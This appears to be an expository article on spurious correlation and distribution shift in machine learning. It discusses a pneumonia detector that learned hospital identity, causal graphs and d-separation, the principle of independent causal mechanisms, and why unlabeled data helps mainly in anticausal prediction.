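# Causal and anticausal views of spurious correlation and distribution shift

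## Predictors, changing environments and causal graphs

A predictor in machine learning estimates one quantity, the target Y, from others, the features X, using associations in past data. Some of those associations hold only in the environment that produced the data, such as a particular hospital, state or year. In another environment the data usually follow a different distribution (a *distribution shift*), and accuracy can fall with little warning. Researchers call an association *spurious*, roughly, when it can change like this while the task stays the same, though they disagree over the exact definition. Those who take a causal view ask which of the processes that generated the data differ between environments, and whether the predictor estimates effects from their causes (causal prediction) or causes from their effects (anticausal prediction), as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease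 from its symptoms.

### A pneumonia detector that recognized hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network scored 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on patients from a hospital network in Indiana.

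Much of that 0.931 came from differences between the hospitals rather than signs of disease in the lungs. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. So in nearly three quarters of the pairs of sick and healthy patients used to compute the pooled score, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained only to identify the hospital from the image, was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sites, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

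This trick doesn't help within a single hospital, where the pneumonia detector scored 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). Its Indiana score of 0.815 was higher than both, so the network had not lost skill there, and the pooled score had overstated its skill from the start.

A second experiment suggests that the shortcut not only inflated scores at familiar hospitals but also lowered them at unfamiliar ones. Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, all with the same overall rate of pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on familiar hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network scored 0.899 on familiar hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The individual Indiana estimates are uncertain because the data contained only 39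 pneumonia cases there, but all four unbalanced training sets gave a lower Indiana score than the balanced one.

Such drops are common. A systematic review cited in *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* found that 81% of studies of deep learning for radiologic diagnosis reported worse performance on outside data. But drops don't always occur, and they depend on the measure. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained classifiers on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. For one of the two networks, average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because the Hanoi labels were cleaner. The cutoffs for raising an alarm, which they had tuned at NIH, transferred poorly. At Stanford, the same network still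 ranked patients well for edema (fluid in the lungs), with an AUC above 0.82, but the share of edema cases it flagged fell from 42.4% to 0.8%.

### What ordinary training promises

The *joint distribution* P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of features and target. It factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

If X is a cough and Y is a lung disease, the first version gives how common coughs are and how likely the disease is in someone who coughs. The second gives how common the disease is and how often people with the disease cough. Both are exact, and Bayes' rule converts one into the other. As long as the distribution doesn't change, it doesn't matter which one we use.

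Training needs a loss function ℓ that penalizes wrong predictions. The goal is a function f with a low *risk*, the expected loss over the whole distribution. Nobody can compute that, because nobody has the distribution, so *empirical risk minimization* substitutes the average over the m training examples:

risk(f) = E[ ℓ(Y, f(X)) ]  ≈  (1/m) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

For the standard logarithmic loss, the function with the lowest true risk is P(Y|X) in the pooled training data. If the token in the corner sharpens P(Y|X), using it is correct by this criterion.

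*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) describes a guarantee that, with high probability, the true risk exceeds the average training loss by at most a margin that shrinks as the number of examples grows relative to the flexibility of the model class. The guarantee assumes that all examples, past and future, are drawn independently from one distribution, so it does not cover accuracy on data from a different distribution.

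A held-out test set from the same sources doesn't reveal the problem either. Zech and colleagues computed all their scores on patients who were not in the training data, so the inflated 0.931 was not overfitting in the usual sense. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the same problem in slides of breast-cancer tissue, which look pinker from one hospital and more purple from another. If one hospital mostly screens healthy people and the other treats cancer, color predicts cancer both in the training data and in any test set from the same two hospitals.

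### The hospital graph

To reason about a second environment one needs some account of what can change. A causal graph supplies it. Here is a small one, in which R is a risk factor (smoking), Y the disease, X the cough as it appears in the patient's chart, and H the hospital:

R → Y → X ← H

Each arrow stands for a direct effect. The *causal parents* of a variable are the variables with arrows into it, so the disease has one parent, smoking, and the charted cough has two. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses a convention in which the environment has no parents and its outgoing arrows mark the processes that differ between environments. If the environment has no arrow to a variable, the process that produces that variable is assumed to be the same everywhere. Drawing the graph this way therefore means assuming that hospitals differ only in how they record coughs.

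A *structural causal model* turns the picture into equations, one per variable:

R := U_R
H := U_H
Y := f_Y(R, U_Y)
X := f_X(Y, H, U_X)

The U terms are noise, meaning everything the model leaves out. The sign := marks an assignment that runs one way: the disease helps to set the cough, and rearranging the algebra does not make the cough set the disease. If the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution splits into one *mechanism* per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents:

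P(R,H,Y,X) = P(R) P(H) P(Y|R) P(X|Y,H)

The assumption that the noise terms are independent can fail. Suppose dust at work both causes the disease and irritates the throat, and nobody recorded the patients' jobs. Dust is then a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded cause of both feature and target. It makes U_Y and U_X dependent, so the product above no longer holds for the recorded variables.

An invented example shows why the graph is useful. At each hospital, 10% of patients have the disease. Nurses at the first hospital note a cough only if the patient mentions it, and they record one for 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. Nurses at the second ask everyone from a checklist, and they record a cough for 90% and 30%, respectively. By Bayes' rule, the probability of disease given a recorded cough is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%, at the first hospital and 0.09 / (0.09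 + 0.27), or 25%, at the second.

These hospitals differ only in how nurses take notes. In the factorization P(Y)P(X|Y), only P(X|Y) changed, while P(Y) stayed at 10%. In P(X)P(Y|X), both factors changed. The share of patients with a charted cough rose from 17% to 36%, and the probability of disease given a charted cough fell from 47% to 25%. A predictor that learned P(Y|X) at the first hospital is therefore badly wrong at the second, although the disease behaves the same way at both. Much of the causal approach assumes *independence of mechanisms*, which implies that real changes tend to affect a single mechanism in the causal factorization but several factors in any other.

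An *intervention* is an outside change to one mechanism that leaves the others as they were. In the equations, it replaces one line, as the checklist replaces f_X. A cruder intervention sets a variable to a constant, which Judea Pearl writes as do(X := 1). If a clerk writes "cough" in every chart at the first hospital, the share of patients with the disease remains 10%, so P(Y=1 | do(X := 1)) is 10%. But P(Y=1 | X=1), the share among patients whose charts came to mention a cough in the normal way, is 47%. *Causal Diagrams* (Greenland and Pearl, 2017) points out that scientists use the word "control" both when an experimenter controls a variable by setting its value and when an epidemiologist controls for a variable by comparing people who already share its value.

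### Reading independences off a graph

Even without data, a graph also implies which variables carry information about which others. The procedure for working this out is *d-separation* (the d stands for "directional"). It traces every path between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and checks whether the path is blocked, which depends on how the arrows meet.

In a *chain*, such as R → Y → X, information flows from end to end, so smokers have more charted coughs. Conditioning on the middle variable stops the flow. Among patients who have the disease, smoking is no further help in predicting the cough. (Any smoker would object that smoking causes coughs by itself. That objection is a request for another arrow, R → X, and with that arrow in place the independence disappears.)

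A *fork* has a common cause in the middle. The pneumonia data call for one, because those hospitals differed in their patients as well as in their equipment. Add an arrow from H to R, and add the metal token T as an effect of H:

T ← H → R → Y

The token and the disease are now correlated, although neither affects the other. The hospital is a *confounder* of the two, and conditioning on it blocks the path between them, so within any one hospital the token does not help detect pneumonia. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also identify the hospital. Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

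Newer networks have the same problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten large networks pretrained on tissue slides. A simple classifier using the internal features of one of them, Phikon-v2, could predict the medical center with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. When a classifier based on the most similar slides got the cancer type wrong with this network, the closest misleading slides came from the patient's own center more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

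A *collider* behaves the opposite way. Two arrows meet at the middle variable, as in Y → X ← H, and the path is blocked unless someone conditions on that variable. In the invented example, the disease rate is 10% at both hospitals, so knowing only the hospital doesn't help predict who is sick. Among charts that mention a cough, however, the rate is 47% at one hospital and 25% at the other. The checklist is another possible explanation for the cough, so it makes the disease less likely. Greenland and Pearl give a more extreme example, in which A and B are independent, each is 0 or 1, and C = A + B. Among people with C = 1, anyone with A = 1 must have B = 0 and vice versa, so the two independent variables become perfectly negatively correlated. A study that enrolls only patients with a charted cough creates this kind of association in its data.

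The general rule, which DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears* adapts from Pearl's book *Causality*, combines these cases. A set of variables S blocks a path if S contains a non-collider on that path, or if the path has a collider and S contains neither that collider nor any of its effects. If S blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given S in any distribution that fits the graph. An open path allows dependence but does not guarantee it, because effects along two paths can happen to cancel.

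### Storks, births and the limits of a good predictor

Robert Matthews, then at Aston University, compared the number of storks with the number of human births across European countries. Priceonomics reports that he found a correlation of 0.62. A correlation that large would occur by chance about once in 125 tries if the two were unrelated. Someone who knew only how many storks a European country has could therefore use that number to make a better guess at its births.

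Suppose a government wants more babies and proposes to release storks. Three graphs fit the data. Storks (X) might bring babies (Y), giving X → Y, babies might attract storks (X ← Y), or something else might drive both (X ← Z → Y). The size of the country is an obvious candidate for Z, since the data give total births rather than births per head. Releasing storks would work as well as the correlation suggests under the first graph, but would have no effect on births under the other two. Schölkopf (2019) stresses in *Causality for Machine Learning* that all three graphs can generate exactly the same distributions over X and Y, so without further assumptions we can't tell which is correct by collecting more counts of storks and births.

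Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this with simulated data on two genes that correlate equally well with a trait. One gene causes the trait, and the other shares a cause with it. Both are useful for predicting the trait in an undisturbed organism, but switching off the first gene weakens the trait, while switching off the second has no effect.

The government's problem and the hospital's problem are closely related. A country that drains its marshes unintentionally intervenes on its stork population. The storks leave but births continue as before, so a formula that had predicted births well from stork numbers now predicts too few. Moving to a new environment is often like an unannounced intervention on an unidentified mechanism. Which parts of a learned association still hold after the move, and can a learner identify them?

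A stable predictor may exist even when it cannot be learned from the available data. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) discusses a model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia. Patients with asthma died less often in the training data because doctors tended to send them to intensive care. That association would not hold at a hospital with a different admission policy. The probability of death given pneumonia, asthma and whether the patient went to intensive care would stay the same, but it could not be learned from the training data because they did not record who went to intensive care.

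## The principle that causal mechanisms are independent

The two invented hospitals differed in only one mechanism, note-taking. The general assumption behind such examples is the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*. As Schölkopf and von Kügelgen state it, the process that generates a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other".

Weather stations, each with an altitude A and an average annual temperature T, illustrate the principle. Raising a place would make it colder, but heating it would not lower its altitude, so A causes T and the causal factorization is P(A)P(T|A). The terrain and people's choices about where to put stations determine P(A), while the physics of the atmosphere determines P(T|A). Austria and Switzerland can therefore have quite different P(A) and nearly the same P(T|A).

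For example, suppose that in two countries 90% of high stations are cold and 10% of low ones are, but that 20% of stations are high in the first country and 50% in the second. The same rule for predicting temperature from altitude works in both countries, but a rule for predicting altitude from temperature has to change, because the probability that a cold station is high is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, in the first country and 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%, in the second.

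### Influence, information and sparse change

The word "independent" covers more than one claim, and one can be true when another is false. One claim, about influence, is that changing one mechanism does not change the others. If the Swiss moved half their stations uphill, P(A) would change but the atmosphere would not. The definition of an intervention already assumes this.

Another claim is that knowing one mechanism gives you no information about another. For example, you can't work out how fast temperature falls with height from a complete list of the altitudes of Swiss stations. This applies even to a single dataset in which nothing has changed. Schölkopf's example is the Beuchet chair, two separate objects that look like one chair from a special vantage point. People who see a chair there have assumed that the layout of the objects has nothing to do with where they happen to be standing,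 which is nearly always a safe assumption.

Altitude and temperature are strongly correlated even if their mechanisms are independent. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) makes the same distinction, applying the principle to the distributions, as objects that can be described, and not to the random variables.

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen separately hypothesize that small real-world changes in a distribution affect few mechanisms at once, which they call *sparse mechanism shift*. If this holds, a learner in a new environment has to relearn only one or two mechanisms. The hypothesis doesn't follow from the claims about influence and information, because all the mechanisms could change at once, independently of one another. The hospitals in the pneumonia study seem closer to that case, since their patients and equipment differ, and they would contradict the hypothesis if it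 weren't limited to small changes.

### From gas pedals to shortest descriptions

Economists made the claim about influence long before machine learning researchers did. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) imagined someone who runs speed tests on a flat, dry road and finds an accurate relation between pressure on the gas pedal and a car's top speed. This relation is enough for driving the car, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it can fail as soon as any part of the car changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little *autonomy*, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal of autonomy, because they still describe some parts of the car when other parts change.

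Haavelmo made autonomy a matter of degree. The more of an economy's conceivable structures a relation holds in, the more autonomous it is. A relation derived by combining others is never more autonomous than they are, and is usually less so. (P(A|T) is one such relation, since Bayes' rule derives it from P(A) and P(T|A).) He thought that telling original relations from derived ones required some knowledge of the phenomena, not just mathematics.

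He also distinguished autonomy from persistence. The pedal relation can last for years if nothing on the car breaks, so a long run of good predictions is weak evidence that a relation is autonomous. John Aldrich argued in a 1989 history of these ideas, which Schölkopf cites, that the most basic question about any relation is how autonomous it is.

The claim about information got a formal version from Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*. They use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Two objects share information if one program for both can be shorter than two separate programs. For a cause X and an effect Y, independent mechanisms share none:

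K(P(X,Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X))

The equation holds up to a constant that depends on the programming language. With more variables, the right side has one term for each mechanism.

Their worked example has a switch X, which is at −1 or 1 with equal probability, and a reading Y, which follows a bell curve with mean μ + λX and standard deviation σ. In the causal direction, P(X) is a fair coin and has no parameters to describe, while P(Y|X) needs μ, λ and σ. In the other direction, P(Y) is a mixture of two bell curves, and describing it already takes all three numbers. The probability that the switch is at 1, given a reading y, is

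P(X=1|y) = ½ (1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²))

To write that down, we need μ and λ/σ² again. Someone who believed that Y causes X would have to assume a mechanism that turns readings into switch positions, with its threshold exactly midway between the two curves and its sensitivity exactly matched to their spacing and width. With almost any other settings, the joint distribution would no longer consist of two bell curves.

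A counting argument shows why this is typical. If P(X) is one of N possible distributions and P(Y|X) is one of M, then P(Y) and P(X|Y) can each take as many as N × M forms, because each depends on both P(X) and P(Y|X).

Nobody can apply the definition directly, because no algorithm computes K in general. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) repeats another objection, that nobody ever knows a joint distribution completely. Janzing and Schölkopf suggest describing probabilities only to a chosen accuracy, but for two binary variables this leaves very little to describe or compare. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) treats the principle as informal, with several concrete versions. Among these it includes the claim about unlabeled data that von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues develop in *Semi-supervised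 learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* (2019).

### Why y = x² looks different backwards

Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, replaced program length with a quantity that can be computed. They studied the case without noise, in which each variable fixes the other exactly. (Earlier methods had relied on noise added to the effect.)

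Take Y = X², with X uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The probability that Y is at most y is

P(Y ≤ y) = P(X ≤ √y) = √y

and differentiating gives the density of Y:

p(y) = 1/(2√y)

The inverse function, which turns Y back into X, is g(y) = √y. Its slope is 1/(2√y), which is also the density of Y. A tenth of all Y values fall in the lowest hundredth of the range, and g stretches that hundredth over a tenth of the range of X. If Y were the cause, this match would be a strange coincidence. There is no such match in the causal direction, because the density of X is flat and contains no information about the squaring.

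The argument extends to other inputs. Let f be any smooth increasing function from the interval onto itself, with inverse g, and let p(x) be any density. Daniušis and colleagues interpret "the input is independent of the function" as zero covariance between p(x) and log f′(x), with x spread evenly over the interval:

∫ p(x) log f′(x) dx = ∫ log f′(x) dx

Now substitute y = f(x). The slope f′(x) equals 1/g′(y), and the condition becomes

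∫ p(y) log g′(y) dy = ∫ g′(y) log g′(y) dy

Subtracting ∫ log g′(y) dy from both sides gives the covariance in the backward direction:

Cov(p(y), log g′(y)) = ∫ (g′(y) − 1) log g′(y) dy

The two factors under the integral always have the same sign, so the result is never negative, and it is zero only if f(x) = x. For any other f, independence in the forward direction therefore implies dependence in the backward direction. For y = x², the covariance is 0 forwards and ½ backwards.

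The method depends on the zero-covariance condition, whose justification Daniušis and colleagues call the most delicate part of their theory. The condition is easy to violate. Suppose that X still causes Y = X², but X has density 2x instead of a uniform one. Then Y is uniform, the covariance is ½ forwards and 0 backwards, and the method wrongly infers that Y causes X. An engineer who wanted evenly spread outputs would choose this input distribution.

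### What many environments add

Without assumptions like these, data from one unchanging distribution can't determine the causal direction, as with storks and births, but data from many environments can. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) builds on a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti about *exchangeable* observations, whose joint probability doesn't depend on their order. According to the theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no observations behaves as if someone had drawn a hidden parameter θ at random and then repeatedly tossed a coin that lands heads with probability θ.

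Their causal version concerns pairs (X₁,Y₁), (X₂,Y₂) and so on. Besides exchangeability it requires that, once we know the first n values of X, the next one carries no information about the first n values of Y:

(Y₁, …, Yₙ) ⊥ Xₙ₊₁ | (X₁, …, Xₙ)

(The sign ⊥ means "is independent of".) Under these conditions, P(X) has a hidden parameter θ, P(Y|X) has a hidden parameter ψ, and the two parameters are statistically independent. Each environment is a fresh draw of both. The mechanisms are then independent in the ordinary statistical sense that, across many environments, knowing θ does not help in guessing ψ. This does not require sparse change, since both mechanisms can differ in every environment.

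Two observations from each environment are enough to test the causal direction. Suppose two weather stations are in the same country, which is equally likely to be either of the two invented ones. A high station is cold with probability 90%, whatever the altitude of the other station. But a cold station is high with probability 86% if the other station is also cold, and 81% if the other is warm, because a second cold station makes the mountainous country more likely. Only the rule from altitude to temperature is unaffected by the other station. If the countries had identical distributions, the other station would not affect the rule in either direction, and the test could not choose between the two directions.

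In simulations with two variables, the share of correct answers rose to 100% as Guo and colleagues increased the number of environments from 100 to 4,000. They generated 10,000 environments for graphs with three variables and 100,000 for graphs with four. By comparison, Zech and colleagues had three hospital systems. Using more than two observations per environment might reduce the number of environments needed, which Guo and colleagues leave to future work. Their method also assumes that there are no hidden confounders. They prove what data must look like if mechanisms vary independently, but whether the mechanisms of real hospitals vary this way remains an open question.

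### Tuned mechanisms, coarse variables and local laws

Physics offers some of the best support for the principle. A beam of light carries no information about an object's shape until it strikes the object. This is why photographs show the past and not the future, even though the microscopic laws of physics work equally well in reverse. Schölkopf describes a proof that if a system's initial state is algorithmically independent of its dynamics, the complexity of the state never decreases. This result is the second law of thermodynamics if we treat complexity as entropy.

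The principle fits machines and living things less well. Cold weather cools a house through the walls, but it also turns on the heating, which warms the house. A good thermostat makes the two effects cancel, so the indoor temperature doesn't correlate with the weather even though the weather affects it. Shivering and sweating do much the same for body temperature. Such cancellation requires one mechanism's settings to match another's, which is the kind of mutual adjustment that the algorithmic version of the principle excludes. In markets, this adjustment is normal. Haavelmo described firms and households as choosing the best response to the conditions they face, and wrote that in the economy as a whole "everything depends upon everything else". Hospitals also adapt. One that sees a lot of pneumonia has more reason to buy a better scanner, so P(Y) and P(X|Y) could easily vary together.

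Janzing and Schölkopf compare P(X) to a source that emits values and P(Y|X) to a machine that processes them. They argue that if the two share information, something besides those values must connect them, such as an engineer who designed both. When no graph over the recorded variables has independent mechanisms, they reject all of those graphs and infer a hidden common cause, selective sampling or a feedback loop. This makes the principle very hard to refute, because every failure is attributed to something left out of the graph. It also offers little help to someone who needs a predictor now and has no record of what connects the two.

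A better reply separates the claim that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged from the claim that one mechanism carries no information about the others. Evolution fitted the eye to sunlight, so the retina's sensitivity carries information about the sun. But switching on a red lamp doesn't change the retina's structure. The example therefore contradicts only the claim about information, and for most distribution shifts it is the claim about influence that matters. Markets remain the hard case, because traders can adapt to a change within a day.

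Coarse variables cause a different problem. Total cholesterol includes LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which does not. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount but affect the risk quite differently. P(heart disease | total cholesterol) then varies with diet, even if the body's response to each kind of cholesterol is the same everywhere. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen concede that variables suitable for a high-level causal model "may well be the exception rather than the rule".

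The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that portable mechanisms are common. In her view, causal regularities are local because they come from a particular arrangement of parts, which she calls a nomological machine, and last only as long as that arrangement does. The parts may not be separable either. In her example of a carburetor, several causal relations depend on the shape of the same chamber, so nobody can alter one of them alone. The weather station data partly support her view. Quito, at about 2,850 meters, has an average temperature of around 14°C, while Alpine stations at that height average below freezing, so the P(T|A) found in the Alps does not hold in Quito.

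Daniel Hausman and James Woodward, who defend modularity against Cartwright, hold that distinct mechanisms can, at least in principle, be disturbed separately. On that view, if relations in a model always change together, the model should be revised. The chamber's shape should be a variable in the carburetor model, and latitude should be a second parent of temperature. P(T | A, latitude) holds over far more of the world than P(T | A). Haavelmo had already granted that autonomy is relative, because any set of relations may rest on a more basic set that would hold under more changes.

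*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) treats independent mechanisms as an empirical premise that holds approximately in many natural systems, not as a universal principle. It also assumes that environments often change in ways that resemble targeted interventions. Where they don't, a relation that stays constant may reflect a stable confounder rather than a cause. How much independence a predictor needs therefore depends on where people will use it. A rule fitted in Switzerland that predicts temperature from altitude alone can work in Austria, but not in Ecuador, where the latitude is very different.

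## Predicting effects from causes and causes from effects

With the invented weather stations, the rule for predicting temperature from altitude carried over to a second country, but the rule for predicting altitude from temperature did not. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, asked what this asymmetry implies for machine learning. Anticausal prediction, in which the target causes the features, is common. For example, when someone writes a 7, their intention to write that digit causes the image on the page, and a program that recognizes the digit must infer the intention from the image.

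### What survives a change

In causal prediction, P(Y|X) is the mechanism that produces the target, and it stays the same if only P(X) changes. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin copies of their genes. Genomes differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery may not, so a model that predicts splicing from a genetic sequence could work for a species it wasn't trained on. Even then, the model may need adjusting, because training on limited data tends to produce a simple function that fits well where most of the training inputs were but can be wrong elsewhere.

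In anticausal prediction, the mechanism is P(X|Y), and the predictor needs

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X)

which generally changes whenever P(Y) does. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with X = Y + noise, where Y and the noise are both uniform. For example, suppose that parcels weigh anything from 0 to 10 kg with equal probability, and that a bad scale adds an error spread evenly between −1 and 1 kg. The average reading for a parcel of a given weight is simply that weight, whatever parcels people send. In the other direction, a reading of x means that the weight is between x − 1 and x + 1, but it must also be between 0 and 10. The best estimate is the midpoint of the range that remains:

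E(Y | X = x) = (x + 1)/2  for x below 1
E(Y | X = x) = x  for x from 1 to 9
E(Y | X = x) = (x + 9)/2  for x above 9

The bends at 1 and 9 depend on the parcels as well as the scale. If the post office stops accepting parcels over 5 kg, the upper bend moves from 9 to 4, and the best estimate for a reading of 5 kg falls to 4.5 kg, even though the scale is unchanged. (The bends disappear if the weights and the errors have ranges of equal width, but the resulting straight line still depends on the range of the weights.) Anyone who knows the new P(Y) can correct the estimate with Bayes' rule.

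Medicine has both causal and anticausal prediction tasks. Prognosis often predicts an outcome from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol, while diagnosis usually predicts a disease from its effects. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) shows how this difference affects two common measures of accuracy. AUC, which compares sick patients with healthy ones, depends on P(X|Y). *Calibration*, which measures whether, for example, 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill, depends on P(Y|X). If only the distribution of the cause changes, a diagnostic model should therefore keep its AUC but lose its calibration, while a well-calibrated prognostic model should stay calibrated but change in AUC. If a model keeps both at a new hospital, the two groups of patients were probably too similar for a strong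 test.

The available data fit the half of this prediction that concerns AUC, but there were no usable figures on calibration. In 1,170 external validations of 342 models for cardiovascular disease, the variance of the change in AUC was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). However, only 16 of those validations, covering 11 models, were diagnostic. The split between prognostic and diagnostic models also only roughly matches the split between causal and anticausal prediction, since many diagnostic models include age, which is a cause of disease. As van Amsterdam acknowledges, other reviews have found that the share of sick patients a test detects varies with how common the disease is, which a purely anticausal model rules out.

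### Why unlabeled data should help in only one direction

Labels are often expensive, so *semi-supervised learning* combines a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones. Schölkopf and colleagues predicted that this is pointless in causal prediction. Unlabeled examples improve the estimate of P(X), but if X is the cause, P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X). If X is the effect, then

P(X) = Σ P(X|y) P(y)

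where the sum runs over the possible values y of the target. P(X) is then a mixture of the same ingredients that determine P(Y|X), so learning about one can help with the other.

The two positions of the earlier switch give readings around μ − λ and μ + λ, with standard deviation σ. To infer the position from a reading, we need all three numbers. We can estimate μ, σ and the size of λ from a long list of readings with no record of the switch, because the readings form two bell curves. We then need only a few labeled readings to find the sign of λ, which determines which curve belongs to which position. To predict the reading from the position, we need the same three numbers, but we can't estimate any of them from a long list of positions alone, because it only records coin tosses.

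Existing semi-supervised methods already assumed a link between P(X) and P(Y|X). The *cluster assumption* holds that points in the same cluster of P(X) have the same label, and a related assumption places the boundary between classes where P(X) is low. Independent mechanisms rule out such a link when X is the cause, but a hidden confounder can create one. Unlabeled data should therefore be able to help in anticausal or confounded problems, though this is not guaranteed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite work showing that the cluster assumption can make a classifier worse even when each of two classes forms a single bell curve.

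The prediction needs the claim that mechanisms carry no information about each other, which is stronger than the claim that changing one leaves the others alone. Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, show where this assumption enters. Let θ describe the distribution of the cause and ψ the mechanism, and suppose that a learner's prior beliefs about them are independent. After labeled data D and unlabeled causes D′, the learner believes

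p(θ, ψ | D, D′) = p(θ | D, D′) p(ψ | D)

and D′ is absent from the factor for ψ. If the prior links θ and ψ, unlabeled causes do change beliefs about the mechanism. In one example, the prior correlation is 0.75, the true θ is 1, and the learner sees unlimited causes but no effects at all. Its best guess for ψ still moves from 0 to 0.75. Geiger and Kern point out that this information came from the prior, not the data. But such a prior could be correct. If hospitals that see more pneumonia buy better scanners, a learner who knows this can reasonably infer something about the scanner from the patients. Whether unlabeled causes are useless in practice is therefore an empirical question about how often real mechanisms share information.

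Unlabeled data can also help regardless of whether X causes Y or Y causes X. When a model is too simple to match P(Y|X) everywhere, unlabeled data show which inputs are common enough for its errors to matter.

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, calculated how much unlabeled data could be worth in the best case. They studied the *excess risk*, which is the expected loss beyond that of the best possible predictor. With m labeled and n unlabeled examples from the same distribution, it shrinks in proportion to

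k/m  in causal prediction
(k′ + 1)/(m + n)  in anticausal prediction

where k is the number of values the feature can take and k′ is the number of classes. In the anticausal case, an unlabeled example is worth as much as a labeled one. With 100 labeled and 9,900 unlabeled examples, the denominator is 100 in the first formula and 10,000 in the second.

This result assumes that the learner knows the general form of each distribution and that P(X) determines the parameters, apart from which class is which. The assumption holds for bell curves, but not for a single yes-or-no symptom. At the first invented hospital, 10% of patients have the disease and 17% of charts mention a cough. A disease rate of 50%, with coughs in 24% of sick patients' charts and 10% of healthy patients' charts, would also give 17%. More unlabeled charts wouldn't distinguish these two possibilities, even though the cough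 is an effect of the disease.

### The evidence on unlabeled data

Schölkopf and colleagues used three published comparisons instead of running new experiments. They judged the causal direction of each dataset and checked where unlabeled data had helped.

The first comparison covered eight benchmark datasets with 100 labeled examples each. Unlabeled data helped on most of the anticausal or confounded datasets and made no significant difference on the causal one. However, the 11 semi-supervised methods were not extensions of the ordinary classifiers in the comparison, so they could have done better or worse for reasons other than the unlabeled data. The second comparison, on 26 datasets from the UCI repository, avoided this problem by using self-training, in which a classifier predicts labels for the unlabeled examples and then retrains on those predictions. Self-training reduced the error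 on several anticausal or confounded datasets but did not significantly reduce it on the three causal ones.

The third comparison covered 31 regression datasets, in which the target is a number. Unlabeled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p = 0.0156. For the nine causal datasets it gave p = 0.6523. The test ranks the differences by size and calculates how often random plus and minus signs would produce a result at least as lopsided. Seven datasets allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/128, or 0.0156. Improvements on all seven datasets would give this value however small they were. For nine datasets the minimum is 2/512, or 0.004, so the test could have detected a consistent benefit on the causal datasets, but it could easily have missed a benefit on only a few of them.

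The categories are a bigger concern. Schölkopf and colleagues assigned them by judgment, though before analyzing the regression results. They could label a dataset anticausal if even one feature was an effect of the target, and causal if they judged it to be mainly causal. The two classification comparisons included only four causal datasets in total, so almost any other peculiarity of those four could explain the result.

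In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) assembled many more cases from research on language. They classified a task as causal if the input came first when people collected the data, and anticausal if the target came first. Summarization is causal because people write the summary after the article, whereas guessing an author's characteristics from a text is anticausal. In published results, unlabeled data improved performance by an average of 0.04 points in 55 causal cases and 1.70 points in 50 anticausal ones (p = 0.011). The causal results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.23 points. The 105 cases also come from only nine kinds of task, so a difference between tasks, such as parsing sentences being harder to improve than classifying reviews, could be mistaken for an effect of causal direction. Jin and colleagues also warn of possible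 selection bias.

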